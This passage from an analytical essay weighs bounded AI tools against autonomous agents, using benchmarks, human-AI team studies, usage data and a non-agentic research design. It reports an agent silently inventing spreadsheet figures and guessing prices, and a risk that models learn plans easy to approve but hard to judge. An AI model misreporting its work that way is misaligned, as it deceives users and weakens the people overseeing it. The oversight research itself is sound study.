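|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 1 | 9.7 hours | 77 seconds |
| Agent | 1.8 | 15.6 hours | 124 seconds |
| Agent with audit | 5.2 | 25.1 hours | 200 seconds |

The audit nearly tripled the agent's price, which sounds prohibitive until one sees that the whole job cost at most about $6.

Restricting a model's choices can save money. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) compared a "hands-off" agent with a more closely directed "hands-on" one on 849 tasks, each requiring a proof that software written in Rust is correct. The table gives each agent's success rate and average cost per task.

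| Model | Hands-off | Hands-on |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17%, $0.80 | 41%, $0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 50%, $1.30 | 56%, $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64%, $6.70 | 58%, $1.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81%, $5.60 | 67%, $1.50 |

Direction helped the two weaker models and held back the two stronger ones, which fits the view that restrictions reduce performance more as AI improves. But Sonnet 4.5 could make two directed attempts for $3, and software can check which proof is valid. The first attempt solved 67% of the tasks, so the second would need to solve 14 of every 33 that remained to match the undirected agent's 81%. The directed agent would then have the same success rate at little more than half the price.

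### Why fair comparisons are rare

Nobody has built a frontier-scale model to a non-agentic design, so researchers mostly restrict models that developers trained to act. This can understate how well bounded systems could perform. A model that rarely had its actions blocked in training may respond poorly when one is blocked, as the low recovery rates in the customer-service test suggest, but a developer could train it to handle blocked actions.

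Testing a restricted agent in place of a bounded tool can also make the tool look better, because the agent keeps skills it learned from rewards that a pure predictor would never get. In 2020, Hubinger considered it an open question whether powerful AI needs explicit training as an agent. Since then, according to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, has driven gains in coding and mathematics. A developer who gives up that training may lose much more performance than one who adds an approval step to a finished agent.

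A fair test would give both designs the same budget, count the hours people spend helping each, and score only the work done within the rules. The developer of the non-agentic model would also have to finish it quickly. If agents' horizons keep doubling every four months, a model that takes a year to build will compete with agents whose horizons are eight times as long as when the work began.

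## Do people and AI working together beat AI working alone?

A bounded tool always works with a person, so whether it can compete with an autonomous agent depends on what that person adds. Some buyers will accept the delay of involving a person if the person and the tool together do better work than an agent alone. But the person may instead make the work worse, even though the buyer pays extra to involve them.

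To find out, researchers need to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same tasks. Few studies of agents measure all three.

### When teams fall short

The best evidence comes from just before agents became common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people, AI and teams. To put different kinds of scores on one scale, they used a statistic called Hedges' g, which is roughly

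g = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, teams beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns, with the same AI accuracy and the same screen layout for each task:

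| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't. In the hotel test, letting people make the final decision lowered performance by four percentage points.

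Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, but the kind of task did. Teams lost 0.27 when they had to choose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when they had to create something, though the gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

These experiments mostly tested AI that labelled things or made predictions, and they measured the quality of the answers. They don't show whether keeping a person involved prevents rare disasters, which is often the reason for involving a person.

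### Trials with agents

Agents do whole jobs, so researchers can compare them with workers directly. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four agents on 16 office tasks, such as analysing stock data and designing a logo. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time than the freelancers. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model.

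However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Saving $22 per task leaves plenty of money to pay for checking, but checking only helps if the checker can tell which numbers are invented.

The study tested teamwork only on a small scale. Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus did the analysis correctly, and 69% faster than a person working alone.

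Some of the freelancers also chose to use AI. Those who asked it for help with a single step (augmentation) worked 24% faster than those without it, while those who handed over the whole task (automation) were 18% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. But the freelancers weren't assigned to these groups, and those who handed over whole tasks tended to have less expertise.

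METR's randomised trials compare people using AI with people working without it, but don't test AI working alone. Each developer submits a list of tasks, and each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) in a trial of 246 tasks. The developers believed that AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*), so people can evidently be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

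METR's (2026) follow-up covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for developers returning from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found time savings of 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

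*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents working alone with agents that got human help. It used 322 fairly simple jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and experts wrote a checklist for each job. An agent completed a job only if its work met every item marked critical or important. If it failed, an expert explained what was wrong with its work on each item, and the agent could try again.

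| Model | Completed at first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

This probably overstates what the experts added, because some second attempts would have succeeded without feedback, and the study didn't measure how many. The researchers also work for Upwork, which earns money when companies hire freelancers. Feedback also costs money, and if checking the work and explaining the failures costs an average of $5 per job, Claude's improvement justifies it only for jobs worth more than about $43.

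*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for teams. The study simulated the computer files of five office workers, including outdated drafts and confusing folder names. A typical task was to write a market strategy based on nine documents in different folders. On a set of 100 tasks, twenty experts who could use agents met 80.7% of the requirements. The best agent working alone, which ran on GLM-5.1, met about 60%, and the average across 15 combinations of model and scaffold was 45%. Agents did worse on harder tasks, while the experts' results hardly changed.

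But no experts worked without agents, so the lead of about 20 points may be due entirely to the experts' own ability. The agents may have saved them time or even hindered them.

Newer models are better, but they still fall short of good staff on open-ended work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in October, in which the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

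In Epoch's tests, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any firm that wants to replace its human reviewers with the same models. Epoch didn't test people and AI working together, but its grades suggest that a skilled person could improve what the models produce.

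### What happened in chess

Teams of people and AI seem to do well while people are still better than the AI at the task. People used to be better than AI at chess, but they no longer are.

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both men, which took away much of Kasparov's advantage.

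In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted people, computers and any combination of them. Teams of people and computers beat even the strongest machines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers and defeated grandmasters who also had computer help. They were weaker players than the grandmasters, but they were very good at running several programs, comparing the answers and choosing which positions to examine more deeply.

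Then the programs improved much faster than people did, and the human blunders that Gwern describes began to decide games. The best programs are now so much stronger than any grandmaster that a person who overrules them is almost certainly making a mistake. In correspondence chess, players may use computers and have days to think about each move, but nearly all top-level games end in draws, which leaves a person very little room to add anything.

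Chess was an easy case for machines. The rules stay the same, everything relevant is on the board, and nobody disputes who won, so a program can learn from millions of games against itself. AI alone will probably also come to outperform people and AI working together on other tasks with these features, such as writing proofs that software can check or speeding up code that has a complete set of tests. The same is probably true of some image classification, where the right answer eventually becomes known. People can still choose which theorem to prove, but a person who approves each step of the proof will sooner or later make it worse.

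Work is less likely to follow the pattern of chess if the goal is vague or keeps changing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used an agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices vary by day, and participants who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. A smarter agent wouldn't know which price the family had in mind either, though it could ask. On other tasks, people changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the first results.

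Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes the best models as reliable on well-defined tasks and unreliable on more open-ended parts of a job. In Workspace-Bench, most agents did better with the files of a programmer or researcher than with those of a product or operations manager, whose tasks involved vaguer requests and more strategy.

The boundary is moving, though, and getting harder to see. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick writes that these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts. That also makes them harder for a reviewer to look for.

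### How checking wears out

Chess programs overtook people, and in other jobs people may also get worse at checking the AI's work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". Engineers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to take over when something goes wrong. But as the automation improves, the operator gets less practice, loses track of what the system is doing, and becomes less prepared for the rare cases it can't handle.

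Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening with AI agents. An agent that keeps asking for permission causes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. People are also prone to automation bias, accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. For example, some experienced programmers assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

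Skill fades more slowly. Someone who stops writing code loses the knowledge needed to judge it, and a beginner who always uses an agent may never acquire that knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking. Some of this evidence is indirect. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but that is weak evidence of how many bugs a programmer will miss after a year of working with agents.

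Poor checking could also affect later models. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, tired users who approve any fluent explanation reward the model for fluency. The model may then learn to produce plans that are easy to approve but hard to judge. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a risk but haven't measured it.

Even people who aren't tired miss many of an agent's mistakes. In the aquarium task, part of a one-hour session, ten of twelve attempts ended with the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated one. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer. The participants all worked for a large technology company, and they knew how agents work. Their agent, Magentic-UI, showed its plan, its actions and screenshots, but many participants found this record too long and repetitive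 to check.

### Better interfaces and fewer checks

One reply is that the checks are badly designed, and that people would do better with fewer interruptions and clearer information. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, and that software check whatever doesn't require judgment. Reviewers could write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, take regular breaks, and do some of the work without AI to stay in practice.

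Employers could also plant errors in an agent's work to measure what share of mistakes their reviewers catch. A firm needs to know this to decide whether the reviewers' checks are worth the cost. But planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

They are less convinced that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one.

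Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea of a better interface directly. Twelve people, most of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged the agent's finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
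| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. The comparison is rough, though, because each kind of summary came with different questions.

The researchers then linked the checklist to the agent's full record and tested this new interface on twelve other people. People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 seconds using the ordinary record. But overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance in such a small study. The new interface also made people more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6), which may make those mistakes harder to correct.

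The results for the three summaries can also show how a useful reviewer becomes a harmful one as the agent improves. Let e be the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches, and r the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The reviewer rejects more wrong answers than right ones only if

e × c > (1 − e) × r

With the short text, reviewers rejected 52% of wrong answers (c) and 17% of right ones (r). At those rates, if half of an agent's answers are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 answers rejects 26 wrong ones and about 8 right ones. If only a tenth are wrong, the reviewer rejects about 5 wrong ones and 15 right ones. Twelve people are far too few for reliable rates, but any reviewer who sometimes rejects good work will reject more right answers than wrong ones if the agent gets good enough.

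The harm from mistaken rejections therefore depends heavily on what happens next. If the reviewer's verdict is final, all 15 wrongly rejected answers are lost. If a rejection only prompts a second look, most of them can survive, and the main drawback is the extra time.

Giving people the parts of a job they do best may work even better than giving them a veto over all of it. The person who found the files for Manus worked this way, as did the amateurs who managed three chess computers. Only three of the more than 100 experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues divided the work between people and AI in advance. On average, those teams beat both people alone and AI alone by 0.22, but with so few results, the true effect could be anywhere from a moderate loss to a large gain.

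## How much do users hand over to AI in practice?

If Gwern is right that people want agents because agents do the whole job, users should hand over more of their work as AI improves. AI companies can see whether they do. Anthropic publishes detailed figures in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. A model labels the conversations, so staff don't have to read them.

### Automation and augmentation

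The index sorts conversations into five types, which Anthropic defines in its September 2025 report, *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption*:

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task to complete with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
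| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

"Translate this document" counts as directive. Asking the AI to edit an email and then to make it more casual counts as a feedback loop, though it could easily pass for task iteration. The labels also don't cover what users do after the conversation. HR Dive quotes an Anthropic example in which a user asks for a full memo, which counts as automation, and then edits it alone, which would be augmentation.

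Automation in this sense is different from autonomy. A chatbot that translates a contract has done the whole task, but it is still a tool. A programmer who spends an afternoon discussing changes with a coding agent may count as augmenting, even if the agent edits files and runs commands the whole time. A rise in automation therefore means people are handing over more whole tasks, but possibly to tools rather than autonomous agents.

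### The trend on Claude.ai

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, the shares moved up and then partly back down:

| Date of the data | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

In August 2025, automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. Anthropic thought this was because the models had improved or users had learned to trust them with complete tasks. By November, more than half of the rise in directive use had disappeared. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still saw a long-term trend toward automation, since automation's share was higher in November than in January. But Anthropic's next report showed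 that augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026.

The labels are also uncertain because they depend on which model assigns them. Anthropic labeled the August conversations with a newer model than it had used for the previous report. When it ran the older model on the same conversations, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the fall between August and November.

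Some work has also moved off the Claude.ai website. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of Claude.ai conversations about computing and mathematics fell by 18%, while programmers did more of their work through Claude Code and other software connected to Claude. Delegation can therefore grow even if the automation share stays the same both on the website and elsewhere. For example, if automation makes up 45% of use on the website and 77% elsewhere, reducing the website's share of use from half to a quarter raises the overall automation share from 61% to 69%.

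### What businesses automate

The 77% in that example comes from Anthropic's data on how businesses use Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets them connect their own programs to it. In August 2025, 77% of this use was automation and only 12% was augmentation, as Landymore reported for the technology site Futurism. The article described the 77% as a share of businesses, but Anthropic counted uses, so a few customers with heavy traffic could account for much of it.

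The share is high partly because a program sends the requests, often with nobody present to reply. Office work, such as processing documents, managing email and scheduling, made up 13% of API use by November 2025. In the three months to February 2026, the shares of sales and finance work each at least doubled. The sales work included researching possible customers and drafting emails to them. In finance, Claude monitored markets, proposed investments and kept traders informed.

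Much of this work suits bounded systems. The company's own scaffold controls the model, and a program that proposes an investment to a trader is a tool even if it writes the proposal without help. Businesses can automate a lot without giving an AI much freedom to choose its actions. However, we can't tell from API data how many of those sales emails are sent without anyone reading them first.

Anthropic reported that automation on its API fell sharply in February 2026, but this may have little to do with how much businesses delegate. By then Claude Code made up a large share of the traffic, and it splits one coding job into many small requests, each labeled separately.

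In the API data, the most common tasks tend to cost more than the rarer ones, and Anthropic concludes that businesses care more about whether a model can do the job than about its price. If so, customers may stay with a safer design that uses more computing to match its rivals, but leave one that is cheaper and does worse work.

### The same task in two products

How much people delegate to AI varies by product and task. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. Websites, games and presentations scored high because they leave many choices open, while translations and calculations scored low because the request largely determines the answer.

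Claude Code had the higher rating for 26 of 31 kinds of output, with an average gap of 0.37 points. About a third of the gap arose because people used Claude Code for different kinds of work, and the rest because they delegated more when doing the same kinds of work. For a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

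Claude Code users also tend to choose more capable models, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, the difference was still 0.26 points. The product's design therefore seems to matter, though users also choose the product that suits how they want to work. Someone who wants to discuss every paragraph, for example, will probably open a chat window instead of Claude Code.

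For the same report, Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations. In the best-paid third, users took 1.53 times as many turns as in the worst-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn. Anthropic interprets this to mean that if people stay involved in the most valuable work, AI looks more like a helper than a replacement.

But better-paid tasks are also bigger. Multiplying the two figures gives about twice as much output per conversation, so although users took more turns in total, they took roughly a quarter fewer for each page Claude produced. People also left the most decisions to Claude for the kinds of output that used the most computing.

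### From approving to watching

Claude Code asks permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. This may be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users caught. Experienced users may also give Claude harder work that needs more correction.

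The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users' trust and ambition were growing along with the AI's ability. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users arrived.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Data from its own staff provide some support. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

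Anthropic also mentions Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, but acknowledges that this measures how long the tasks take humans. An agent that works seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest runs may already have been close to the model's limit. The agent would also fail about half of such tasks, so users have good reason to supervise it.

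Removing the approval step wouldn't remove most of the delays. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so for these reasons, among others:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
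| To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

A more capable agent might choose the approach itself, but it would still need the user to supply a missing password. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures are shares of stops and don't measure how long each stop lasted, so a few approvals could still cause long waits if the user is away.

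To look beyond Claude Code, Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its API. It estimated that 73% of the actions had some human involvement, though this is an upper limit because the model that labelled them sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for simple tasks and 67% for complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise agents less on longer tasks, where there are more chances for error.

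Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company that required approval for those alone would interrupt its agents about once in every 125 actions. That is a small burden, which supports the case for bounded agents. But the figure depends on a model's classification of the actions, and nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where people can easily test and undo changes. A reversible action can also do a lot of harm before anyone notices it, as happened at the shop with the double sales tax.

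### Do people who delegate more get better results?

In chat, more experienced users tend to delegate less. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to iterate on a task and much less likely to hand over the whole task. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task.

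That is weak evidence that collaboration works better, because Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it before the six months were up. The finding still counts against the idea that learning what AI can do is enough to make people delegate more. Experienced Claude Code users did delegate more, perhaps because programmers can test the code afterwards, which people can't do with strategic advice.

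In an Anthropic study that linked about 9,700 survey responses to samples of each person's sessions, people with a larger share of automated sessions were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay and their chances of finding a new job. They reported learning as much from AI as other people did, although skills can fade without the person noticing. People who are already enthusiastic about AI may be more willing to delegate to it. Self-reports can also be wrong, as METR's first trial showed when developers felt faster while working more slowly.

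Choosing an agent can be rational even when its work is worse. If a person needs three hours to write a report that deserves a score of 90, and an agent can produce one that deserves 75 from a single prompt, many people will accept the 75 to save the time. Usage data can show that buyers find an agent competitive for a job, but only a controlled test can show whether its work is better.

### What companies report

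Surveys of businesses usually measure how many use AI rather than how much work they delegate to it. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16% had agents running processes across teams or from end to end. A company counts toward the 57% whether its agents do most of the work or almost none of it.

Firms often use tools and agents side by side. Microsoft's *AI at work* describes companies where marketing staff draft campaigns with an assistant, engineers have agents run tests, and the finance department experiments with fully automated reports. People may also start by delegating the parts of a job they care about least. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) found that about half of the product's use was for tasks that are part of many jobs but rarely anyone's main responsibility.

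Interviews give a better idea of what happens after a company hands work over. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, from new AI firms to century-old manufacturers. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles around the AI. Some firms moved staff to the work that was now holding everyone up, such as code review, sales judgment and strategic decisions (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026). The results don't represent the whole economy, because the researchers chose the companies for variety and all of the companies were Anthropic's customers.

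Employees also used coding agents to build software for themselves. Of roughly 100 such programs, 80% automated something people had done by hand, such as updating a spreadsheet. This makes it harder to treat agents and bounded systems as competitors, because an agent can write a simple program that then does the same fixed job every day. But someone has to maintain that program. One large law firm dropped a plan to build its own recruitment dashboard this way after working out the cost, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the study.

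Delegation can also push work onto colleagues. Staff at one company used the term "Claude grenade" for the long AI-written documents that enthusiasts sent around, including seven pages of instructions for the IT department. Each took the sender a few seconds, but the reader might need more than ten minutes to work out what the sender wanted. The sender's usage data would make this look like very efficient automation because it would leave out the reader's time.

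Most of the gains went to employers. 虎嗅网 reports that among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs, and 7% directly benefited employees. Workers therefore have a reason to keep quiet about what they delegate to AI. One executive found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI was saving them, because it was ten hours a week and they wanted to spend it walking their dogs. Surveys of managers will miss some of this delegation.

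## Does scientific discovery need an AI that chooses its own actions?

Companies mostly delegate work that somebody already knows how to do. In research, nobody knows the answer in advance, and Gwern thinks tools there will learn less and reason worse than an AI that chooses its own actions, in addition to getting less done.

### Gwern's argument about intelligence

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* contains what Gwern calls a trivial proof. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing except give an answer. Where actions don't help, the agent performs as well as the tool, and where they do help, it performs better. If T is the set of possible tools, A is the larger set of possible agents, and V measures how well a system performs, then

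max V over A ≥ max V over T

Gwern's argument requires that the agent have enough data to learn when to stop acting and work long enough to benefit from its exploration. The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but real developers have limited budgets. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing to train, and may need either more or less data. A tool could therefore outperform an agent built on the same budget.

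The proof also considers the tool alone. In use, a person or a scaffold can run an experiment for the tool and return the result. That combination can act, so it isn't in the set T, and the proof doesn't show that it ranks below the agent.

Most of Gwern's evidence is about how much actions help in practice. Here, a neural network "acts" even when it focuses on part of an image, spends longer on a hard question, looks something up in a memory, or selects the next examples to train on. These abilities have improved AI a great deal. But a chatbot that focuses on the important words and thinks for ten minutes is still a tool if all it does afterwards is print an answer.

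The argument is stronger where the useful data don't exist yet. The Go program AlphaGo reached about professional level by learning to predict the moves in recorded human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it reached positions that never appear in human games. Gwern also imagines a robot arm that has to learn to grip from a record of random movements. Random movements almost never end in a grip, so the record contains nothing to learn from, but a system that tries a movement and adjusts it will learn to grip. Records of human work also have gaps because experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained on these records may go badly wrong in situations the experts avoided.

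AlphaGo could play millions of games because each one took almost no time or money. Laboratory experiments take much more of both, so it matters how much a scientist gains by using the results of each one to choose the next.

### Ten tests on a line

Suppose an enzyme stops working at some temperature between 0 and 100 °C, and a biologist can run only ten tests. Each test shows whether the enzyme still works at one temperature. If she fixes all ten temperatures in advance, the best she can do is space them evenly, which splits the range into eleven parts of about 9 degrees each. The results then show which part contains the temperature where the enzyme stops working.

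If she chooses each temperature after seeing the previous result, she can start at 50 and halve the range every time. After ten tests, she has narrowed it to 1/1024 of its original size, or about a tenth of a degree. She would need 1,023 tests to do as well if she fixed them all in advance. In general, n tests leave 1/(n + 1) of the range if she fixes them in advance and 1/2ⁿ if she chooses them one at a time.

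Waiting for each result takes time, however. If every round takes a week and the laboratory can run several tests at once, ten tests give her these options:

| Rounds | Tests in each round | Range left | In degrees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1/11 | 9.1 | 1 week |
| 2 | 5 | 1/36 | 2.8 | 2 weeks |
| 5 | 2 | 1/243 | 0.4 | 5 weeks |
| 10 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 10 weeks |

Adaptive choice is valuable, as Gwern says, but it doesn't require an agent. The biologist repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range and keeps the half that contains the threshold. A few lines of code can follow that fixed rule. The code has no goals about the outside world, can't order more equipment, and stops after ten tests. Medical researchers do something similar when they specify in a trial's plan, before the first patient arrives, which results would end the trial early.

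Real research is harder because the possible experiments don't lie on a line, and nobody knows where the middle is. A good predictor could estimate it, though. If an experiment has a yes-or-no result and the predictor gives "yes" a probability of p, the expected information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.47 bits when p is 90%. If the tests are equally reliable and all the unknowns matter equally, a scaffold could query the predictor about a thousand possible experiments and recommend the one whose p is closest to 50%. On the temperature line, this rule exactly reproduces the biologist's halving. A person or another system still has to come up with the thousand experiments, because no simple rule does that.

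### The Scientist AI Predictor

The design that Bengio and colleagues set out in July 2026 divides research roughly between a predictor, which judges what is probably true, and separate code, which decides what to look up or try next.

The developers would first turn the training data into statements that are either true or false, and mark each one as a fact or as somebody's claim. "This drug blocks scarring" becomes "a 2019 paper claimed that this drug blocks scarring", which is true even if the drug is useless. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts. The model then has to estimate whether the drug works, treating that as one possible explanation for the claim. An ordinary language model, by contrast, learns to continue text the way people would, and it may pick up the writers' goals along with their knowledge.

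Training pushes the model toward the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement is true given some starting assumptions and all the data. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of candidate drugs work, and that laboratories publish a positive result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 drugs, 80 that work and 180 that don't would get a positive paper, so a drug with a positive paper has an 80/260, or about 31%, chance of working. A model that imitates the literature would tend to write that the drug works.

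For a hard question, a component called the Explainer first proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. People can read the statements afterwards.

The rule against rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers also bars developers from choosing between two saved versions on that basis. If somebody acts on a prediction and records the outcome, the record can go into the data for a later model as one more observation to explain.

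In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that such a system would lose to its rivals because a competitive AI has to run experiments, ask questions and adapt as it goes. They reply that the system can do all of this as long as the scaffold, rather than the Predictor, takes the actions. The scaffold searches databases and runs code under written criteria that people can audit, and the Predictor receives the results as information about the current question. If a trained component selects the searches, its developers should reward it for making the predictions more accurate, not for any effect on the world.

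That is a good answer to the claim that a non-agentic AI can only wait for data, but it includes no measurements of quality, speed or price, so it doesn't show that the system would keep up with autonomous agents. Without rewards for finished work, the Predictor would also have to learn how to run a research project from records of other people's projects.

Much of the system is also unbuilt. Bengio and colleagues list what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but have no finished algorithm for it. Their accuracy results hold only in the limit of infinite data and computing. They assume the Predictor's factual judgment will carry over from mathematics and measured science to subjects where almost all the text is claims, and say researchers still need to check this.

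Their safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous models among untrained ones with about the same score on the training objective, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The paper gives reasons to think both are small, but nobody can compute either directly. It also leaves the design of a scaffold with full research abilities to later work, and that scaffold is the part that would have to compete with agents.

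### Does finishing long projects require wanting something?

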